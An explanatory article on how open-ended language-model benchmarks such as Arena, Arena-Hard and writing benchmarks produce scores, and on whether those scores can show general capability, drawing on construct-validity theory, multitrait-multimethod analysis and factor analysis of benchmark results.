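# Open-ended benchmarks and the general capability of language models: what the scores can and cannot show

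## What is an open-ended benchmark, and how does it produce a score?

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a way to score every model's responses on the same terms. The most common kind consists of questions with known answers. An open-ended benchmark consists of requests with many acceptable answers, such as a story, an essay or a piece of advice, and people or another language model grade the responses. The best known is Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that people widely cite Arena's leaderboard as a measure of model quality. Whether votes and grades can support such a general conclusion depends partly on how they are produced.

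### Prompts with and without an answer key

The Remote Associates Test, which psychologists use to study creative thinking, is scored with an answer key. Each question gives three words, and the test-taker must find a single word that connects them. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", for which the answer is "cheese". A program can mark any response by comparing it with the stored answer. Automatic tests mark code in much the same way, by running it and checking whether it produces the right output.

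Now suppose a nurse asks two models for career advice: "I have been a nurse for eleven years, and my hospital has offered me a job in management. It pays more, but I would stop seeing patients. Should I take it?" There is no correct answer to store, because "yes" could be sound advice for one nurse and poor advice for another, and most of the value of a reply lies in its reasons anyway. Model A writes 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) under four headings, with a bulleted list of pros and cons. Model B writes 200 tokens of plain prose and suggests asking the hospital whether she could keep one clinical shift a week.

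*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. A person or a model then has to judge the replies. People can vote on them, an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) can compare them, or a grader can mark each one against a written list of criteria.

### Votes between two answers

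Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, relies on visitors' votes. A visitor types the nurse's question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then picks A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after that choice, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the reveal do not count. The site supplies no prompts in this mode, so the mix of questions depends on what visitors ask.

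Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to choose between two replies rather than mark each out of ten, because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Two visitors might give the same reply a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two replies they prefer. The site opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Arena put the total at more than five million by February 2026.

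Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove some of the votes on heavily repeated prompts, as well as conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### From votes to ratings

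Each vote concerns two models, while a leaderboard has to put all of them in order. Arena gets from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assigns every language model a single number, its strength $s$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

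Equal strengths give a probability of one half. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary.

For publication, the strengths go onto a scale like that of chess ratings, in which one unit of $s$ is worth about 174 points. In terms of the published ratings $R$ the formula becomes

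$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. The probability that A wins is therefore 1/1.56, or 64%. Conversely, if A and B were the only models on the site and A won 64 of their 100 contests, the fit would place A 100 points ahead. A 100-point lead still leaves the weaker model with more than a third of the votes. The stronger model's share rises to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400 points.

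The formula also covers pairs of models that no one has compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200, and A's expected share against C is 76%. This assumes that one number per model is enough. If voters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of single numbers could reproduce the cycle, and the fitted scores would be a compromise. Chiang and colleagues note that with the right calculation the margins of error remain usable even where the assumption fails. Those margins show how precisely the compromise has been estimated, but not how fully it describes what voters liked.

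Arena's leaderboard shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the ratings. Two models whose spreads overlap count as tied, even though one is listed above the other.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted votes from their own voting site using Arena's method, and counted both "tie" and "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Two excellent answers to the nurse would then have the same effect on the ratings as two useless ones. The ratings therefore show how a model compares with the others on the site, but not whether any of them gives good advice.

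### Style control

Model A's reply to the nurse was three times as long as B's and had headings and bullets. If it wins, the visitor may have liked the advice, or the layout, or both. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed to separate the two by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula as if it were a further contestant:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

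The four $z$ terms describe how the two answers differ in length, list items, headers and bold text. The $\gamma$ terms are weights estimated from the votes at the same time as the strengths. According to Huang and colleagues, the leaderboard has shown the adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

For each feature, the program subtracts B's count from A's and divides the result by the sum of the two counts. For the nurse's replies, the length term is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200), or 0.5. The program divides by the sum because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable when added to a 500-token answer, where the term is 0.02, but they double a 20-token answer, where it is 0.33. The division also gives one header against none the same value, 1, as ten headers against none. The program then rescales each feature by how much it typically varies across contests, so that the weights are comparable.

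For example, suppose the weight on length is 0.25, A's answer is longer by one typical unit of variation, and the two answers match in formatting. If the two models were equally strong, A would win 56% of the votes because of length alone, the same share a 43-point lead would give it. The adjustment attributes those 43 points to length rather than to A. A style-controlled lead of 100 points therefore means that a model should win 64% of votes when the two answers have the same length and formatting.

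Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote that the adjusted number should reflect more of a model's "intrinsic ability". They also conceded the analysis's main weakness, that it relies on observed votes and nobody assigned the reply lengths at random. If a reply is longer because it works through the problem, the adjustment can remove credit that the model earned. The adjustment can also remove too little, because flattery, warmth and a confident tone are not among the four features, and any votes they win stay in the rating.

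Arena has since adjusted for other distortions in the same way. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site turns into a comparison partway through. Its staff noticed that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat, so they added a term for each effect.

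### An AI judge in place of the voter

Votes are slow and expensive to collect, and a developer who wants to test a new version every week cannot wait for thousands of them. Several benchmarks therefore still compare responses but use an automated judge instead of human voters.

Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) presented in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, consists of 500 prompts drawn from 200,000 that visitors to Arena had typed. A language model checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The researchers removed prompts with fewer than six. They would probably have removed the nurse's question, since it leaves much unsaid and hardly calls for technical accuracy. According to the paper, the remaining prompts are mostly well-defined technical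 problems. So a benchmark can be open-ended in the sense of having no answer key and still contain little of the advice and storytelling that the term suggests.

If the nurse's question had survived, the model under test would have answered it. For each prompt, the judge receives that model's answer together with one from a fixed baseline model, an early GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one model's answer to strongly preferring the other's. The judge sees each pair again in reverse order because AI judges tend to favour an answer for its position, among other errors. Five hundred prompts produce 1,000 judgments for each model, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns them into an estimated win rate against the baseline.

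*WildBench* (2024) also draws on real users' requests and uses an AI judge to grade the answers. It selects difficult requests, often with several constraints, and people reviewed every task in the final set. The version that Huang and colleagues ran has 1,022 prompts.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing is narrower. Schapiro and colleagues describe 32 prompts that test things models find hard, such as humour, romance and a sense of physical space. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet compares two models' pieces, and the results are converted into ratings like those used in chess. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reprints an adapted form of the judge's instructions, which require it to name a winner on each of eight criteria and show the margin with one to five plus signs. In that paper's own experiments, the story with more plus signs in total wins. A story could therefore win five criteria by one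 plus sign each and still lose to a story that won the other three by two each. Human voters on Arena make a similar trade-off, but privately and without a fixed rule.

Arena now also offers a method in between. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena's AutoEvals have ranked models since July 2026 using reward models, which are programs that score answers based on patterns in millions of past votes.

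### Grading against a rubric

In the remaining method, the grader marks each answer separately instead of comparing answers, using a written list of criteria called a rubric. For the nurse, the grader might give up to ten points each for dealing with pay, dealing with the loss of patients, writing clearly and suggesting a concrete next step.

Mazur Creative Writing long worked this way. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original version, in which each model wrote 500 short stories, and every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven language models graded each story on 16 questions about qualities such as plot, atmosphere and originality, and about how well the required elements fitted in. The score was the average mark, from 0 to 10. The required elements are a clever feature because they add something nearly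 checkable, such as whether a story contains a lighthouse, to a task that otherwise has no answer key.

Someone still has to decide how to combine the marks. *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, by the user lechmazur, describes a later version with 18 questions. The eight on craft carried 60% of the weight, and the ten on required elements carried 40%. This version also replaced the ordinary average with one that takes the square root of each mark, averages the roots, and squares the result, so that low marks pull the score down more.

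In the nurse example, suppose the four criteria have equal weight. A's reply earns 9, 9, 9 and then 1 for its missing next step, while B's earns 6, 7, 7 and 7. A wins on the ordinary average, 7.0 to 6.75, but B wins on the square-root average, 6.7 to 6.25, so the choice of average decides the winner even though the replies and marks are the same.

A rubric grade, unlike a vote, does not in principle depend on which other models took part. Mazur's project has nevertheless switched from rubric grades to comparisons between pairs of stories. A model's rating can now change when other models join or leave the pool, even if its stories stay the same, and such ratings do not fit on a fixed scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, stopped updating its copy of the scores because of the switch. A "Mazur score" may therefore be a rubric grade or a pairwise rating, depending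 on its date.

### Comparing two rankings

To find out whether an open-ended benchmark agrees with some other measure, researchers usually ask whether the two put models in the same order. The standard tool is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. Here are five invented models, ranked by an advice benchmark and by a coding test:

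| Model | Rank on advice | Rank on coding | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the formula for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (\text{sum of squared differences})}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

which gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

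With only five models, a ρ of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Eight of the 120 possible orderings give 0.8 or more, so a coding test that ordered the models at random would reach that level about one time in fifteen. A small sample can also make agreement look weaker than it is. If the coding test puts P last and keeps Q, R, S and T in their original order, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ falls to 0, although the two measures agree about every pair that does not include P.

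Ranks also omit the size of the gaps between models' scores. In their paper on Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues describe two benchmarks that favour the same model, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 90%. Rank correlation does not distinguish between them. Some researchers report Pearson's correlation, $r$, which is calculated from the scores and so reflects the gaps, though a single model with an extreme score can dominate it.

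### What a score might be evidence for

Suppose model B scores well above model A on one of these benchmarks. One possible conclusion is that B answers such prompts better. For the nurse, this means that B gives sounder advice, and evidence for that has to come from a source such as an experienced career counsellor or a follow-up of people who acted on the advice. Visitors to Arena vote within minutes, before trying any advice. An AI judge or a rubric provides evidence only to the extent that the judge grades correctly and the criteria are the right ones. The prompts matter too, since 32 story openings are a small sample of the writing people ask for.

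It is a separate claim that people prefer B, and it could be true even if B's advice were worse. Arena's votes are direct evidence about this claim. On a poster for *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues named "human satisfaction" as the ultimate measure, which is a statement about preference. But the voters chose to visit the site and chose which questions to ask, so a claim about people in general needs a wider sample. For a benchmark with an AI judge, the evidence would be agreement between the judge's choices and those of people who read the same answers.

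Votes on career advice, however many, cannot alone establish the most ambitious interpretation, that B is more capable in general and will also write better code or solve harder math problems. That requires results from other tasks, preferably ones that a program marks against an answer key, so that the two measures do not share a grader. Researchers treat this as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure.

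People readily infer capability from preference. Li and colleagues call Arena-Hard a "reliable predictor of downstream model performance" because it agrees with Arena's rankings, which are based on what voters liked. Arena announced in February 2026 that Max, a service built on its votes, sends each prompt to the "most capable" model for it. Both statements may be correct, but votes are evidence of preference, and inferring capability from them needs separate support.

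Overlap in content between these benchmarks and coding tests complicates that support. The *Chatbot Arena* poster reports that 280,000 of 1.5 million votes (19%) were on coding prompts, and Arena-Hard's filter selects for technical problems. If either benchmark's scores agree with those of a coding test, part of the agreement may come from the benchmark's own coding questions. Evidence that models good at open-ended requests are also good at coding would have to come from prompts without code, such as the nurse's.

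## How do researchers argue that a benchmark measures what it claims?

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone ranked language models. Nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a test score, so the case for an anxiety test has to be indirect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to make such a case in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their view, construct validity is at issue whenever no outside standard or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being tested, which is true of good writing and good advice.

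"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. Other results then become relevant. If X also correlates with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, that is what one would expect of an anxiety test. If it has almost no correlation with the students' career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation.

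Researchers mainly use four kinds of evidence to argue that a benchmark measures what it claims: its prompts are representative, its graders agree with experts, its scores agree with other tests in the expected pattern, and its scores predict outcomes outside the test.

### How often benchmark makers offer evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by the language model GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 specialists then chose the final 445 and answered the same questions about each.

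Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined the quality they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Classifying the articles took a good deal of judgment. On 46 articles that the team reviewed twice, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

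The review is also weak evidence about open-ended benchmarks. Of the benchmarks it covers, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer. Only 3.1% relied entirely on an AI judge and 1.8% entirely on human ratings, together about 22 articles. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any reused material. They should also check whether models saw the questions in training, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues applied this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They found the benchmark generally valid for school maths, but wanted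 more clarity where people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Inferring general capability from story writing is a much larger step than inferring logical reasoning from school maths.

### Representative prompts

Cronbach and Meehl say that test makers should show a test's content is representative by defining the full range of items they care about and sampling from it systematically. Makers of open-ended benchmarks usually argue instead that their prompts come from real users. Real requests are a better basis than prompts a researcher made up, but Arena-Hard and WildBench keep only the harder ones, and those come from people who happened to use a particular service.

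Benchmark designers often compromise by using material that is easy to obtain. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took all their tasks from such material, and another 27.0% took some of them from it. The reviewers give the example of an exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

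The full range of creative writing prompts is hard to define because nobody has a list of all the stories people might want. Even with a perfect sample of prompts, the grader might not recognise a good answer.

### Graders who agree with experts

Makers of benchmarks that use an AI judge typically report how often it agrees with human graders. High agreement means that the judge can stand in for those graders on similar answers, but it doesn't show that the graders are right. Cronbach and Meehl warned that the standard used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating, like the test, is based on a small sample of behaviour. An editor who rates models after reading one story by each is also relying on a small sample.

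A grader can also agree with experts for the wrong reason. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined AI grading of second-language writing on separate criteria, such as complexity. When GPT-4.1 was asked for a complexity grade, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.848 with human complexity scores. When it was asked for an overall grade, with no mention of complexity, the correlation with those same scores rose to 0.927. So a model can appear to grade complexity well by tracking overall quality. The same could be true of the 18 questions in Mazur's writing benchmark. If all 18 marks follow one general impression, the weights attached to them make little difference.

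An AI judge may also share the habits of the models it grades. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 responses as its main standard and treated AI ratings as secondary.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

Scores from two tests of the same quality should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). In the review, 35.2% of articles compared their results with those of similar benchmarks. The argument for Arena-Hard, for instance, relied heavily on its close agreement with Arena's ranking.

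When researchers validate a benchmark by comparing it with another, the other benchmark needs validating too. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may themselves be invalid. If the graders of three writing benchmarks all favour long stories, for example, their rankings could agree closely, and the makers of each could cite the other two in support, although all three may be measuring length. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because either test could be flawed or the two may not measure the same thing.

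Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to illustrate their answer to this circularity. People first had reason to trust a column of mercury because it rose when things felt hotter, even though touch is a poor measure of temperature. But different observers agreed on the reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. By then, people had better reason to trust the thermometer than touch. An imperfect standard can therefore be a reasonable starting point if the new measure goes on to reveal regularities that the old one missed. For a writing benchmark, agreement with Arena would be only the first of these steps.

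### Prediction outside the test

The remaining kind of evidence comes from outside benchmarks. For example, a high score on career advice might predict that people who follow the model's advice are still content with their decision a year later. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of articles compared results with a more realistic setting, but in their detailed counts only 23 entries did so. For another 119, the reviewers had recorded that the benchmark was itself realistic, which describes its prompts rather than what its scores predict.

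If a writing score predicted success at office work, it would be useful to anyone choosing a model, whatever the explanation. But the prediction alone would not show that writing and office work draw on the same capability. Newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, so the score might predict success only because those models also write better. To support the claim of a shared capability, the score would have to predict differences between models of similar size and age.

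### A matrix that separates quality from method

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that every test combines a quality with a way of measuring it. Scores on two tests can therefore agree because the tests measure the same quality or because they use the same method. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods.

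Suppose an AI judge grades thirty models on writing and coding, and human experts separately grade the same models on both, giving four sets of scores. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is when repeated.

| | Writing, AI judge | Coding, AI judge | Writing, experts | Coding, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, AI judge | (0.90) | | | |
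| Coding, AI judge | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Writing, experts | 0.55 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Coding, experts | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

In the table, measures of the same quality by different methods correlate at 0.55 for writing and 0.60 for coding. As Campbell and Fiske require, these correlations are well above zero and higher than those between measures that share neither quality nor method, which are 0.30 and 0.35.

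The matrix fails the next requirement. Two measures of the same quality should agree more than two measures of different qualities that merely share a method. But the AI judge's writing grades agree with its own coding grades at 0.80, far more than they agree with the experts' writing grades. Since writing and coding correlate at only about 0.3 when the graders differ, most of that 0.80 looks like a method effect. Perhaps the judge likes clear headings in stories and in code comments alike. The experts show much less of this, with 0.40 between their two sets of grades. (A fourth requirement, that the qualities relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, needs at least three qualities.)

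Someone who saw only the 0.80 might well conclude that writing and coding are nearly the same ability. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar real case. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like a general attitude to authority. But the researchers had also measured both attitudes with a checklist, and the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10, so the 0.64 was no longer evidence of a general attitude.

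The remaining 0.3 could reflect either a real link between writing and coding or a preference that the judge and the experts share, such as a liking for longer answers. Whether a feature counts as method also depends on the purpose of the test. Attractive layout, for example, counts as method if the aim is to measure sound advice, but is part of the result if the aim is to measure satisfaction. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists unclear boundaries between quality and method among the continuing problems of modern statistical versions of the matrix.

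Existing benchmarks rarely test every ability with every method. For example, the most trustworthy way to test coding is to check the code with a program, which cannot be done for a story. Desai and colleagues therefore had to adapt the approach to apply it to 56 existing benchmarks.

### Three accounts of validity

Correlations like these have to be interpreted, and theorists disagree about what would make a test valid in the first place.

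Cronbach and Meehl hold that a quality gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of stated relations between that quality, other qualities and things people can observe. The makers of a writing benchmark would have to say in advance what should and should not correlate with good writing, and then check. In Cronbach and Meehl's numerical example, creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in scores that the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of what the creativity test reliably measures is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

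A correlation between writing and coding scores can count for or against a writing benchmark, depending on how writing ability is defined. It counts against the benchmark if the two abilities are supposed to be independent, and in its favour if a general capability is supposed to drive both. Anyone who cites such a correlation therefore needs to have said beforehand which relation they expected.

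Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, shifted attention to what people do with scores. His *Validity* (1987) argued that there is only one kind of validity, which requires several lines of evidence and covers both how a score is interpreted and how it is used. For Kane, validating a test means assessing the argument that leads from performance on it to a decision. A publisher using a writing benchmark to choose a model might rely on an argument with four steps, each of which needs support: the grades reflect the quality of the stories, the stories are typical of what the model writes, that quality carries over to the publisher's own books, and the gain justifies the choice. The same score could be good enough for choosing a model to draft greeting cards but useless for choosing one to edit novels. Messick would also consider the consequences of relying on the score, such as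 whether authors end up with blander books.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause differences in the scores. By this standard, correlations would not be enough to validate a writing benchmark. Its makers would need evidence that models differ in something that can properly be called writing ability, and that this causes the differences in their grades. An experiment could at least test other explanations. If adding headings to a story raises its grade while the prose stays the same, something other than writing ability is affecting the grade.

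### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that benchmark makers should use Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. Borsboom's account requires proof that a capability such as reasoning exists inside a model, but research on models' internal workings has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Messick's and Kane's accounts don't require this proof, but Freiesleben thinks they offer little help in defining reasoning. A nomological network defines a capability without requiring anyone to locate it inside the model.

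Under this proposal, researchers first write down the network, then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task in it. They combine the task scores into capability scores and compare the correlations with those the network predicts. If the two sets conflict, researchers change the benchmarks or the network. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-established account of human mental abilities in which narrow tasks belong to broad abilities, with a general factor above them all.

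Psychology's own record is a reason for doubt. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben partly answers this by arguing that while it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, it is easy to run the same model on another benchmark. That is true when a program marks the answers. For stories and advice, it is true only if an AI judge does the grading, which fills in one half of the matrix above. Expert grading, which fills in the other half, remains expensive, and without it a researcher cannot detect the method effect.

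A network borrowed from human psychology may also predict the wrong correlations. In Freiesleben's example, the network predicts that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence. But size affects language models' performance so strongly that scores for the two could easily rise together, even if both benchmarks were sound. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, but accepts that there is no straightforward way to tell whether the measure or the theory is wrong. Unless benchmark makers publish their predictions before they see the data, they could defend a favourite benchmark by adjusting the network to fit the results.

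Freiesleben's choice seems right for the claim that writing scores indicate general capability, because that claim is about how performance on different tasks is related. Kane's approach is more useful to a nurse deciding whose career advice to trust. Freiesleben acknowledges that the accounts can complement one another.

### Can a finite benchmark stand for general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection to benchmarks of general ability, which they compare to the museum in the children's book that inspired their title. Grover, the *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms hold an odd assortment of objects, and a door marked "everything else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a general benchmark has the same problem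 because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. Adding tasks enlarges the assortment without providing a principle for deciding what belongs in it. They would prefer tests with a stated and limited purpose, along with close study of how systems fail.

The best argument is that a benchmark can predict performance on tasks it does not include. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that combining many flawed benchmarks can give a better estimate of a capability than any one alone. Kearns built a statistical model that combines them while accounting separately for language model size and measurement error. Its estimates predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws, which relate a language model's size to its performance. Kearns also found that earlier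 estimates of capability were often little more than proxies for model size.

This answers the complaint that benchmarks are finite, since every test in psychology is finite too. It only partly answers the complaint that benchmarks are chosen arbitrarily. The benchmarks Kearns held out came from the same kind of collection as those used for fitting, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks that nobody has thought to include. Combining benchmarks also doesn't remove an error that they share. For example, the average of ten writing benchmarks scored by the same AI judge would still reflect that judge's preferences.

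## Is there one general capability for benchmarks to measure?

A story-writing score can only indicate general capability if models have such a capability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single quality, *g* or "general intelligence", explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates two claims in this idea. The statistical claim is that scores rise and fall together, so a single number summarises them well. The causal claim is that a single ability makes them do so. For language models, the statistical claim is easy to check and largely true, while the causal claim is still open.

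### How a common factor comes out of a table of scores

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst first rescales every column to the same average and spread, so that marks out of ten count as much as percentages. The analysis then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of scores vary as much as possible across models. This sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

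If $p$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)r}{p}$$

For three benchmarks with correlations of 0.7, the first component's share of the variance is 2.4/3, or 80%. For three unrelated benchmarks, it is 33%. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort), each scored on the same twelve benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81% for that correlation, and the actual share was 79.4%. So a large first component mostly restates that the correlations are high. It does not explain them or provide separate evidence for a general capability.

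Factor analysis goes a step further by dividing each score into two parts:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $j$ on benchmark $i$, and $f_j$ is the model's level on the common factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score specific to the benchmark. Principal component analysis has no separate term for this part, so, as Kearns points out, the effect of an odd answer format can end up in the estimate of capability.

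If a single factor explains the correlations between benchmarks, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. Two writing benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If they correlate at 0.85 instead, they share something besides that factor, which could be writing ability or the same AI judge.

Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the factors larger than chance would produce. This left one factor in Zhu's data. It also left one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where the factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

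### Epoch AI's correlations

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, each pair sharing at least five models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Its staff sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method swaps these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, apparently by mistake.) In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is good convergent evidence, because benchmarks in the same category correlate strongly, but poor discriminant evidence, because benchmarks in different categories correlate almost as strongly.

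Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even, so no single benchmark dominated it. That share is well below Zhu's 79%, but Epoch's table covered more varied benchmarks and had many gaps, which the analyst filled with estimates from the five most similar models.

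The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long practical tasks, and low if they were good with images and the hardest maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

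Scores on a specialised set of benchmarks can largely reflect general capability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined twelve benchmarks meant to test understanding of the physical world. Models' positions on the first component of those twelve had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their positions on a separate set of general benchmarks, and general capability accounted for roughly half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks. The same could be true of a collection of writing benchmarks.

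### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula is close to the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If its capability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2.

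A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the index estimates difficulty and capability together, it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

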